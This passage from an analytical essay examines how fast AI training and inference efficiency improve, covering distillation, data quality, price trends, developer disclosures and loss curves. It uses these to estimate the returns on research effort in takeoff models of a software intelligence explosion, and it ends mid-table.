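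Distillation doesn't raise the frontier by itself. Suppose the best model in the world took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and a rival matches it by distillation with $10^{24}$. The rival couldn't then use the same method with $10^{25}$ FLOP to match a model that would ordinarily take $10^{26}$, as a tenfold efficiency gain would imply, because there is no model that good to learn from. Busbridge and colleagues found that students sometimes outperformed their teachers, but that distillation couldn't beat ordinary training when both had enough data or compute.

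A developer can get around this limit by letting its best model think about problems for a long time, keeping the answers that pass a check, and training the next model to produce similar answers quickly. The next model can then be better than the old one, because it learns from the old model plus a lot of extra computation. The developer has to run that computation, but it is also missing from the usual count.

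### Fast progress without distilled models

The Rosetta Stone study left distilled models out of its main estimate and still found that efficiency improved 6× a year. That estimate should have been much lower if distillation explained most of the measured progress. Anson Ho, one of the study's authors, cites results like this as a reason to doubt that data explains everything. But the study probably didn't exclude all distillation, because developers don't always disclose it and AI-written text has spread across the web that everyone trains on.

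The older perplexity regression is even harder to explain with better data. Most of its models had trained on the benchmark's own training text, and fitting only those models gives nearly the same rate. Better text can't explain why the later ones did better, since they trained on the same text as the earlier ones. Millidge's argument is therefore stronger for the recent benchmark studies, which found rates of 6× or more, than for the original 3×.

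Comparisons of individual models are hard to use to settle the question. One of Byrnes's commenters noted that Gopher, from 2021, matches two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute, even though none of them used distillation or data tailored to the test. Byrnes replied that Gopher's training set contained about 20 times as much text from books. The tenfold difference could come from the books, from DeepMind's methods or from both.

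### Data as an input to takeoff models

Most takeoff models represent software progress as a single level that rises with research effort. If much of that progress comes from better data, the level combines two processes with different inputs. Better algorithms come from researchers and experiments. Better data also requires human experts, stronger models to learn from, and spending on data, which may not grow as quickly as the number of AI researchers.

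To see how much this could matter, suppose software now improves 3× a year and data accounts for two thirds of that on a log scale. Suppose also that AI systems raise research effort tenfold, which speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 2.5 if $\lambda$ is 0.4. The table leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements.

| What happens to progress in data | Software improvement per year |
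|---|---|
| It speeds up as much as algorithms do | 15.8× |
| It continues at today's rate | 5.2× |
| It stops | 2.5× |

In the last case software would improve more slowly than it does today, despite ten times the research effort.

There are good reasons to expect some speed-up. Patel and Han credit Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, with observing that past improvements in datasets look like something automated researchers could find by trial and error. The experiments can also be small. When Li and colleagues ranked ten ways of selecting data, the results for models with 400 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those for models with 7 billion. Training one of the smaller models takes about 26 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip, so a company with 100,000 H100s could test roughly 90,000 datasets a day.

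But the supply of good text to select from eventually runs out. Further gains would have to come from new material, and people now produce much of it. Progress that depends on hiring more experts each year couldn't keep pace with a software intelligence explosion for long, because human experts take years to train. Spending on data can also bias estimates of $r$ upward. If it has grown faster than the modeller's measure of research effort, the modeller will credit researchers with gains that the extra data produced.

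Distillation has a similar limit. One of Byrnes's commenters argued that inventing it gives a one-time jump, after which student models improve only as fast as their teachers. The leading company has to produce its own teacher models.

Forethought expects a slowdown when training data reaches the level of the best human work. Until then, developers can extract quality that already exists in people's heads or in well-made software. After that, AI systems have to create better examples than any they have seen, which is harder and takes compute. Once AI systems invented new methods, they would also lack the tutorials and large codebases that exist for today's methods, and current models need many examples to learn a technique well.

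Forethought still doesn't think data would stop an explosion from accelerating. If the lack of human material makes every step take 50% longer, each step can still be shorter than the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. This judgement can be partly checked, because developers already use data close to the best human level in some fields, such as programming. If software progress hasn't slowed there, reaching that level probably has little effect.

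## The falling cost of running models

Inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run. At about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, the number of AI workers is roughly

$$W = \frac{F}{2Nv}$$

where $F$ is the useful arithmetic the chips do per second, $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and $v$ is how many tokens each worker processes per second. Chips that do $10^{19}$ useful FLOP per second could run a million copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters, each at 50 tokens per second. If a better model did the same work with a third of the parameters, the same chips could run three million. Needing fewer tokens per task would help just as much, since each worker would finish more tasks a day. A takeoff model therefore needs to know how fast the compute per completed task falls at a fixed level of quality.

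The size of the AI workforce depends heavily on which model the chips run. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, multiplied projected chip production by the number of AI agents each chip can run at once. With today's most capable models, the chips could supply as many working hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, they could supply the hours of 8 billion, though the work would presumably be worse.

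Companies rarely publish how much compute their models need per task. They do publish prices, and most estimates of inference efficiency start from those.

### What goes into a price

The price of a task is the amount of compute it takes, times the cost per unit of compute, times the seller's markup. In the made-up example below, all three fall within a year.

| | At the start | A year later | Improvement |
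|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for the task (FLOP) | $10^{17}$ | $3.3 \times 10^{16}$ | 3× |
| Cost of $10^{17}$ FLOP | 10 cents | 7.7 cents | 1.3× |
| Price as a multiple of cost | 2 | 1.2 | 1.67× |
| Price of the task | 20 cents | 3.1 cents | 6.5× |

Customers see prices fall 6.5-fold, but a company with a fixed stock of chips can run only three times as many AI workers, because better hardware doesn't improve the chips it already owns and lower markups don't save any compute. Competition also can't keep cutting prices at the same rate once they are close to cost.

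### How fast prices have fallen

In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match each of several older models on six benchmarks. Prices fell between 9× and 900× a year. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, and cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, scored 53% and cost 12 cents per million tokens. The price fell 310-fold in 21 months, or about 27× a year. Epoch AI's trend line through the record-low prices in between gives 40× a year.

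The slowest rate, 9×, is for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on a coding test over 18 months. The 900× rate is for matching GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond over only seven months, so it has the same problem as the annualised gains between models released weeks apart. Epoch AI noted that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

These prices are per token, which can mislead when newer models use more tokens. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, instead measured the cost per question of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell about 47% a quarter, or 13× a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

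The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. The cost falls 75× a year at first, but only 4.7× a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, some of the early fall comes from shrinking markups. A commenter, Nils Lehr, suggested that investors' money may let companies sell below cost, in which case a growing subsidy would also look like falling cost.

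### From prices to efficiency

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, tried to isolate the part of the fall that came from efficiency. (Hans Gundlach also led the experiments comparing LSTMs with transformers.) They collected old copies of Artificial Analysis's price pages from April 2024 to November 2025, and multiplied each model's token prices by the number of tokens it had used on a benchmark. They then fitted

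$$\ln(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

where $s$ is the model's score and $t$ is time in years. The yearly fall in price at a fixed score is $e^{-\beta_2}$. On GPQA Diamond it was 5.3×, and on a practice version of AIME, a mathematics competition, it was 11.7×.

To remove the effect of markups, they repeated the regression with only open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model and sell access to it, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then divided the result by an estimate of how much cheaper the hardware had become. The table shows how the published figures relate to each other.

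| Yearly factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall, all models | 5.32× | 11.66× |
| Price fall, open-weight models | 4.60× | 4.68× |
| Implied fall in markups | 1.15× | 2.49× |
| Hardware | 1.43× | 1.43× |
| Remaining efficiency gain | 3.22× | 3.28× |

The 90% interval is 1.54× to 6.75× for GPQA Diamond and slightly wider for AIME. Too few open-weight models had scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, to make the same estimate.

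The row for markups is hard to take literally. Companies charge by the token regardless of subject, so their markups shouldn't have fallen more than twice as fast on mathematics questions as on science questions. The gap between closed and open models probably also includes real differences, such as closed developers making faster progress in mathematics. If so, restricting the sample to open models would remove some efficiency gains along with the markups.

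The hardware adjustment has two problems, the smaller of which is arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of a given amount of computation falls 30% a year, but the title of their source gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is a 23% fall in cost. Using 23% would raise the GPQA Diamond estimate from 3.2× to 3.5×.

The other problem, which could matter more, is that chips also need fast memory and fast connections to run large models, and these can improve faster than arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× while computing capacity grew 2.6×, a ratio of about 1.8. If chips had improved in the same way in 2024 and 2025, hardware would account for a 2.3× yearly fall in cost instead of 1.3×, and the efficiency estimate would drop to 2.0×. Li's comparison covers a later period, so this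 shows only how large the error might be.

An earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided the adjustment by using mid-2025 prices for both old and new models, since providers would run both on current hardware. For open models, a regression gave 3× to 4× a year, and trend lines through the cheapest models in each band of performance gave about 12×. But the analysis used prices per token, which don't reflect the extra tokens that newer models generate. The price of output tokens, which make up an AI researcher's reasoning and code, also fell only about half as fast as the price of input tokens.

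### Which models count

The 3.2× estimate depends even more on which models are in the sample. Gundlach and colleagues dropped any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one. With all the open-weight models included, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2× a year. Hardware is assumed to improve faster than that, so after adjusting for it, efficiency appears to get worse, at 0.85× a year (90% interval 0.43× to 1.70×). On AIME the unfiltered estimate is 1.9×.

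They reasonably defend the filter by arguing that buyers choose the cheapest model that does the job, while many developers have other aims, such as speed. A company running automated researchers would presumably choose as those buyers do. But like Scher's trend lines for training compute, the filter also selects for luck, because a new model enters the sample only if it beats every earlier one on score or price.

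The average also combines very different rates at different levels of performance. Among all models, prices fell 31× a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and 1.7× in the lowest. Premium pricing could explain part of this difference, but Gundlach and colleagues also found faster falls at higher scores among open models, where premiums should be small. Takeoff models concern automated AI researchers near the top of the performance range, where efficiency may improve fastest but the price data cover the shortest period.

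### Cheaper tokens, longer answers

The best available model has become more expensive to run, even as prices per token fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model on their benchmarks rose between 3× and 18× a year. Newer models are often larger and reason for longer before they answer. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

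Some benchmark progress comes from spending more on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 1.30 a year among the models that passed the filter, but by only 0.68 at a fixed cost. On AIME, the two rates were closer, at 2.6 and 2.2. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning accounts for more of the progress there, since it can improve a model without making it more expensive to run.

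A company that always uses its newest model could therefore end up running fewer AI researchers. Suppose the cost per task rises 3× a year, at the low end of the range, while markups stay constant and computation gets 1.3× cheaper. The compute per task then rises 3.9× a year, so a fixed stock of chips completes about a quarter as many tasks as the year before. The AI researchers are more capable but fewer, and a takeoff model that increases both their capability and their number with every software improvement would leave out this trade-off.

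The cost of running a model usually comes down again later. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls 5× to 10× a year. At the faster rate, a job that the first capable AI could do for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Part of that fall comes from better hardware and lower markups, so the number of AI workers that a fixed set of chips could run would grow more slowly than the cost falls.

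### Buying cheap inference with training compute

A developer can also make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it. The simplest way is overtraining, which means giving a small model far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss equation shows what this costs. With exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.285 for data, a smaller model can reach the same loss as a compute-optimal one on these terms:

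| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 2.4× | 1.2× |
| A third | 5.3× | 1.8× |
| A fifth | 27× | 5.5× |

For a company that plans to run many copies, the first reductions in model size are well worth the extra training compute. Tripling the number of copies takes only 1.8 times the training compute, if enough good text exists. But the tradeoff soon gets worse, and for a model a tenth of the size, no realistic amount of text would be enough.

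In Epoch AI's price data, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B cost 10 cents per million tokens in July 2024 and scored 71% on MMLU. Sixteen months earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 per million tokens and scored 68%. Meta trained the Llama model on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla, so some of the 20-fold fall in price came from a very long training run.

Distillation makes a similar trade, because a developer spends compute once to train a large teacher and then saves compute every time the smaller student runs. Tadepalli cites a general estimate by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI that cutting inference compute tenfold takes roughly 10 to 100 times as much training compute.

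At that exchange rate, growing training runs alone could explain the whole 3× figure. Frontier training compute has grown about 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the training compute behind cheap models grew as fast, and developers used all of the increase to make models of the same quality cheaper to run, inference compute would fall by between 2.2× ($\sqrt{5}$) and 5× a year without any new ideas. In practice, much of the extra compute goes into making models better, and the trade can't continue indefinitely. But Gundlach and colleagues don't control for training compute, so their estimate includes whatever part of the price fall came from larger training runs.

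Some of the fall in running costs comes from training smaller models for longer. This part wouldn't continue in a software intelligence explosion, because the chips available for training would be fixed. An AI company could shift more of its existing compute to such training once, but after that it would need better methods or data to cut running costs further.

### Do the two 3× figures support each other?

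Ho and colleagues estimated that training efficiency improved about 3× a year, and Gundlach and colleagues got almost the same figure for inference. Tadepalli treats the two estimates as consistent, which would help justify using training studies to estimate the number of AI workers.

The match between the training and inference figures is probably a coincidence. Under the Chinchilla rule, a 3× gain in training efficiency brings only a 1.7× gain in inference efficiency, so a single cause wouldn't produce matching figures. An inference gain of 3.2× a year would imply a training gain of about 10× a year. That matches Anson Ho's best guess for recent progress with post-training included, but this match is also weak evidence, because overtraining and distillation break the rule.

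The two studies also treat extra training compute in opposite ways. If a developer uses an unchanged method to train a smaller model for longer and gets the same performance, inference efficiency rises but training efficiency falls, because reaching that performance took more training compute. The training estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and excludes post-training, while the price estimate covers 20 months in 2024 and 2025 and includes everything that made models cheaper to run.

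In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes attributes the training figure mostly to the transformer's growing advantage at scale and the inference figure mainly to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers distil them into better small models, which reach scores that used to require a large one.

This is plausible, and it fits the finding that models now need fewer active parameters to reach a given score. But overtraining and mixture-of-experts designs would have the same effect, and Byrnes doesn't measure how much each contributed. Repeating the price regression without distilled models would help, though developers don't always disclose which models are distilled.

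A modeller estimating how many AI researchers a company could run should therefore use the inference estimate directly, with its full interval. If inference efficiency improves 3.2× a year, a company that starts with a million AI researchers could run about 10 million equally capable ones on the same chips after two years. At the ends of the 90% interval, it could run 2.4 million or 46 million.

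## What AI developers say about their own efficiency gains

AI developers can measure efficiency directly instead of inferring it from prices or benchmark scores, because they know how much compute each of their training runs used and can train an old method and a new one side by side. They rarely publish the results, because competitors could learn from them. Outsiders have a few remarks by executives and, since November 2026, some measurements of pre-training loss from OpenAI and Anthropic.

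### Amodei's compute multipliers

In his early 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls each efficiency improvement a compute multiplier, which is roughly the compute-equivalent gain, measured in dollars. He writes that every frontier company regularly finds these multipliers, often of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2×, and occasionally about 10×.

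He starts from the yearly gain of 1.68× that Hernandez and Brown, then his colleagues at OpenAI, measured in image recognition in 2020. He thinks progress has probably sped up a lot since, and guesses the total is now "maybe ~4x/year". If the gains multiply, reaching 4× takes two medium multipliers a year, or seven or eight small ones.

Gains of these sizes are believable. Several components that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave similar small or medium gains, and *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Steven Byrnes, credits a newer optimiser called Muon with about 2×. It is much harder to check how often companies find such gains and whether the gains multiply. The gains in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments mostly did not.

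Amodei's essay allows a rough check on the guess of 4× a year. He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and he accepts DeepSeek's figure of $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, which came perhaps nine months later. He also says V3 was worse by about a factor of two on the scaling curve, so a V3 as good as Sonnet would have cost about $12 million. The implied efficiency gain is 2.0× a year if Sonnet cost $20 million and 6.7× if it cost $50 million. That range includes 4×, but it is wide, and the comparison is between two different companies.

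Amodei's 4× may include hardware gains as well as software gains. He counts new hardware among the things that shift the curve, and later in the essay he uses the 4× as a trend in cost. If the figure does include hardware, and hardware gets 1.3× cheaper a year, about 3.1× is left for software. In that case, a takeoff model that tracks hardware separately should use the smaller number.

Post-training probably adds to the 4× a year, since Amodei describes reinforcement learning as a separate kind of progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public rules for managing the risks of its models, contains an informal estimate of 3× a year for post-training. Multiplying the two gives 12× a year, close to Anson Ho's best guess of 10×. But this is weak evidence, because both estimates are informal and come from one company, and some gains may be counted in both.

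### Byrnes's double-counting objection

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that some of these multipliers are really growth in compute. His main example concerns utilisation, the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves. Here it is with made-up numbers of chips:

1. A company has 10,000 chips running at 60% of their peak, which do the work of 6,000 perfect ones.
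2. It buys 10,000 more. The chips now spend longer waiting for data from each other, and utilisation drops to 40%. They do the work of 8,000.
3. Engineers fix the problem and get utilisation back to 60%. The chips do the work of 12,000.

The engineers can fairly say they found a 1.5× multiplier, and an analyst who counts chips will record a 2× rise in compute. Multiplying the two gives 3×, although useful compute only doubled. The same double counting can happen when new chips support a less precise number format that makes arithmetic faster. The chip's specifications already include the gain, and the engineers who got training to work in that format may count it again.

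Gains in utilisation would still matter in a software intelligence explosion, where the number of chips is fixed, but they are limited because utilisation cannot exceed 100%. A company at 40% utilisation can gain at most 2.5× in total.

Byrnes also finds the implied total gain implausible, because Amodei had been working on transformers for about seven years, and 4× a year for seven years is more than 16,000-fold. Some commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate. Byrnes calls that reading too charitable and insists that Amodei must believe in a gain of at least 3,000-fold.

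The commenters have the better reading. Amodei writes that progress has sped up since 2020, and he ties the 4× trend to 2023 and 2024. If the rate was 1.68× until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4× by 2025, the seven-year total is about 330-fold. That isn't outlandish for a figure that may include hardware, since nanochat matches GPT-2 seven years later at 1/600 of the cost. The double-counting problem remains, because it applies to a single year as much as to seven.

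### Less compute than outsiders thought

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said outsiders generally overestimate Anthropic's compute, and he credited many recent gains to better algorithms. He also thinks Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, though the company can't see their data. A LessWrong user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the training figure includes post-training. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models may have used more, since McCandlish's claim covers only "most" models.

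Benchmark studies estimate software's contribution by removing compute growth from total progress, so the result depends on how fast physical compute grew. The best score on Epoch AI's capability index has been rising about 15 points a year, and a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 points, so effective compute has been growing about 46× a year. Software's share of that is 9× if physical compute grew 5×, but 23× if it grew only 2×.

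It is impossible to say which of these is closer to Anthropic's own rate. Calculating a rate requires at least two models with known compute and scores, and McCandlish gave only an upper limit for a group of models he didn't name.

### The loss curves

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of the company's models back to GPT-3.5. He wants developers to use loss as a shared measure of progress and to set safety limits based on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who led the 2020 scaling-law study, responded with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026).

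The table gives some of the figures, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Capability is a score on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they can't be compared with each other.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
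| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. His main objection to using it as a limit is that it misses everything reinforcement learning adds. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Capability rose by 10.5 points from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but an efficiency rate based on loss would show no progress.

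He also thinks loss is easy to manipulate. A developer could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or add a second training objective, to make the loss look worse without weakening the finished product. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose almost nothing by doing this. His third concern is that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

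### Can anyone get a rate out of them?

OpenAI's published figures don't show how much of its models' improvement came from better software and how much from bigger training runs, because they omit training compute. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the company's chart but wished it had training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Separating the two would also require knowing how much the loss on the text used for evaluation falls when only compute rises, which the figures omit too.

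To see how much the missing numbers matter, take Anthropic's loss of 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 0.225 for the internal model of November 2026. Assume a power law with no floor, as in the 2020 study. The yearly software gain is then:

| Exponent on compute | Growth in effective compute | Software, if compute grew 2× a year | Software, if compute grew 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
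| 0.03 | 27× | 13× | 5.3× |
| 0.05 | 7.2× | 3.6× | 1.4× |
| 0.10 | 2.7× | 1.3× | 0.5× |

The table includes both 3× and 13× a year, so people who already believe either figure can find support for it. About the only combination the data rule out is the one in the bottom right corner, which is presumably wrong because it would mean that software got worse. Including a minimum loss would change every row again.

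OpenAI's figures have further problems. They measure average loss per token, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the new method packs the same text into 10% fewer tokens, a model that predicts the text equally well has an 11% higher loss per token. The change could therefore hide real progress in 2024. Mowshowitz adds that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, though OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

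The sharp fall in loss since early 2026 may reflect delayed gains rather than faster software progress, even though it came as AI took over more of the research. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved the problem and released two years of ordinary research at once, along with a lot of unused compute. If so, the measured rates understate progress in the earlier years and overstate it in recent months. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, the loss fell by an average of 0.057 a year, compared with the 0.156 that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate for the recent period alone.

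gw offers this as the default explanation to beat, without claiming it's definitely true, and it seems a reasonable default. It doesn't explain Anthropic's curve, which also got steeper in 2026. But Anthropic's earlier points include several mid-sized Sonnet models and its later ones are mostly larger models, so some of that steepening may just be size.

### What would settle it

Most other disclosures from 2026 are about research activity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude tries to speed up code that trains a small model. The average speedup rose from about 3× in May 2025 to about 52× in April 2026. This does not amount to a 17-fold gain in training efficiency, because the starting code has plenty of slack. A skilled person can make it four times as fast in a day's work, and Anthropic has presumably removed most such slack from its real training code. Anthropic's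 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing three measures: AI's share of research work, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The third would help modellers, but none of them measures how fast efficiency is improving.

Outside inspection has been of limited help. METR's evaluators saw internal evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but to avoid helping other developers, Anthropic redacted most of what they had found most informative.

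The nine economists behind *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* included a wish list of data for labs to publish. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, explain in a note for METR that their own parameter estimates are very loose, and that the most uncertain relationship is how much more capable models speed up algorithmic progress. Independently of their list, the gaps in the 2026 disclosures show what an efficiency rate requires:

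| Data | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Compute for each model on the loss curves, with pre-training and reinforcement learning separate | Whether the fall in 2026 came from larger training runs or better software |
| Loss for one fixed method at several levels of compute | The slope, and so how to convert a fall in loss into a compute saving |
| Each new method against the previous one, at the same compute, in small and large runs | The rate of software progress, and how much of it depends on scale |
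| Compute per completed task at fixed quality | How fast the number of AI workers on the same chips can grow |
| Research staff and experimental compute over the same months | How much progress each increase in research effort buys |

Companies may already have the third item. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they measure their algorithmic progress every few months. If so, they compare each method with a recent one at nearly current scale, and their figures avoid most of the inflation that comes from comparing today's transformers with LSTMs. Davidson has asked companies to publish the data needed to check this. A company could release the ratios without revealing its methods, but competitors would still learn how fast it is progressing.

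## From the efficiency rate to the returns on research effort

Whether automated research would keep speeding up software progress depends on how much research each improvement takes, as well as how fast software is improving. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give the example of an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first doubling of software efficiency takes two papers, or two months, and afterwards the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, they finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows.

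The returns to software research, $r$, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. After full automation, progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. Software could still improve a lot while progress slows. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling after full automation took a month and $r$ were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

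### Deriving r from two growth rates

In the law of motion that most takeoff models use, $g = \delta R^{\lambda} S^{-\beta}$, suppose that research effort $R$ grows at a rate $g_R$. The growth rate of software, $g$, then changes over time according to

$$\frac{d \ln g}{dt} = \lambda g_R - \beta g$$

When software improves at a steady rate, the left-hand side is zero, and

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g}{g_R}$$

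This is convenient because $\lambda$ and $\beta$ are very hard to estimate separately, while their ratio requires only two growth rates.

Once AI does all the research, the research effort from a fixed stock of chips is proportional to the software level. Each doubling of the software level therefore takes $2^{\lambda(1/r-1)}$ times as long as the one before.

Tadepalli uses staff counts at OpenAI and other leading AI companies to estimate the growth of research effort at 0.86 log points a year, or about 2.4×. The table combines this estimate with three rates of software progress. The last column assumes $\lambda$ is 0.4.

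| Software improvement per year | Log points | $r$ | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.10 | 1.28 | 6% shorter |
| 10× | 2.30 | 2.68 | 16% shorter |
| 1.09× | 0.09 | 0.10 | About 11 times as long |

The break-even rate is about 2.4× a year, close to the usual estimate of 3×. The 1.09× rate includes only the gains in Gundlach and colleagues' training experiments that didn't grow with scale, about 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023. Tadepalli averages it with three higher estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on inference prices. The average is 0.92 log points a year, which gives an $r$ of 1.07. Without the 1.09× estimate, the same weights would give an $r$ of 1.26.

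The formula assumes steady progress. The ratio understates $r$ if research effort has recently started growing faster and software progress is still catching up. It overstates $r$ if AI was already doing a significant share of the research, because research effort would then have grown faster than the number of staff. Tadepalli assumes that AI's share was small over the period, which will be harder to defend for newer data.

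### Published estimates

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of the returns on research effort from several fields. They consider Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition the most relevant. It is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4, and it measures research effort by the number of people publishing in the field. Epoch AI's central estimates for other kinds of software range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson also calculated a figure of about 4 for algorithms in general by dividing a typical improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in programming jobs and computer science degrees. They warn readers to be especially skeptical of that figure.

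They then argued that post-training and new capabilities could each double $r$, and their best guess was 1 to 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 for a software intelligence explosion, because past progress happened while researchers were getting more compute every year.

Davidson and Thomas Houlden made the adjustments one at a time in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*.

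| Adjustment | Resulting $r$ |
|---|---|
| Image recognition, training efficiency only | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can't explore new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Improvements are harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final median of 1.2 is close to the starting point only because large adjustments nearly cancel out. Davidson and Houlden give a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and say the results depend heavily on guesswork.

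The change from 1.4 to 2.8 matters especially because it replaces training efficiency with useful research labour. Under the Chinchilla rule, doubling training efficiency lets the same chips run only about 1.4 times as many copies of an equally good model, which is half a doubling. A company could instead use the gain to train a better model, which Davidson and Houlden estimate is worth two doublings in the number of AI researchers, based on small machine learning experiments (about 1.7) and studies of human productivity (about 2.5). At 3× a year, $r$ would be 0.64 if the company only ran more copies, and 2.6 if it trained better models and their estimate is right. The difference between these two cases matters more than whether training efficiency improves 3× or 10× a year.

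Tadepalli doubts that numbers can make up for ability in this way, since no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of a leading AI researcher. In his model, an explosion therefore also requires the share of research tasks that only humans can do to shrink fast enough. He estimates progress on this condition from the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. That progress is about 3.5 times as fast as it needs to be, compared with 1.07 times for efficiency, so he considers efficiency the likelier bottleneck.

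Davidson and Houlden's model also needs a starting speed and an end point. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs that think 30 times as fast. They assume this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. They also assume software could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching a ceiling. In the model, $r$ falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. Starting from 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance, measured in logs, so most of the improvement would happen while progress was slowing.

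Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated $r$ for language models directly. They used the number of published papers on deep learning and language as a measure of research effort, and compared its growth with existing estimates of software progress. Their central estimate is 1.89, and the same method gives 1.26 for computer vision. For most fields, they had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

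Computer chess has much better data, because the ratings of chess programs show progress year by year. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho used these ratings in a 2024 study and estimated the returns on research effort at 0.83, according to Tadepalli's comparison of published estimates. This is the only main estimate with a central value below 1, but computer chess is less similar to language models than image recognition is.

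| Source | Evidence | Central $r$ | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields, adjusted by judgement | – | 1–4 |
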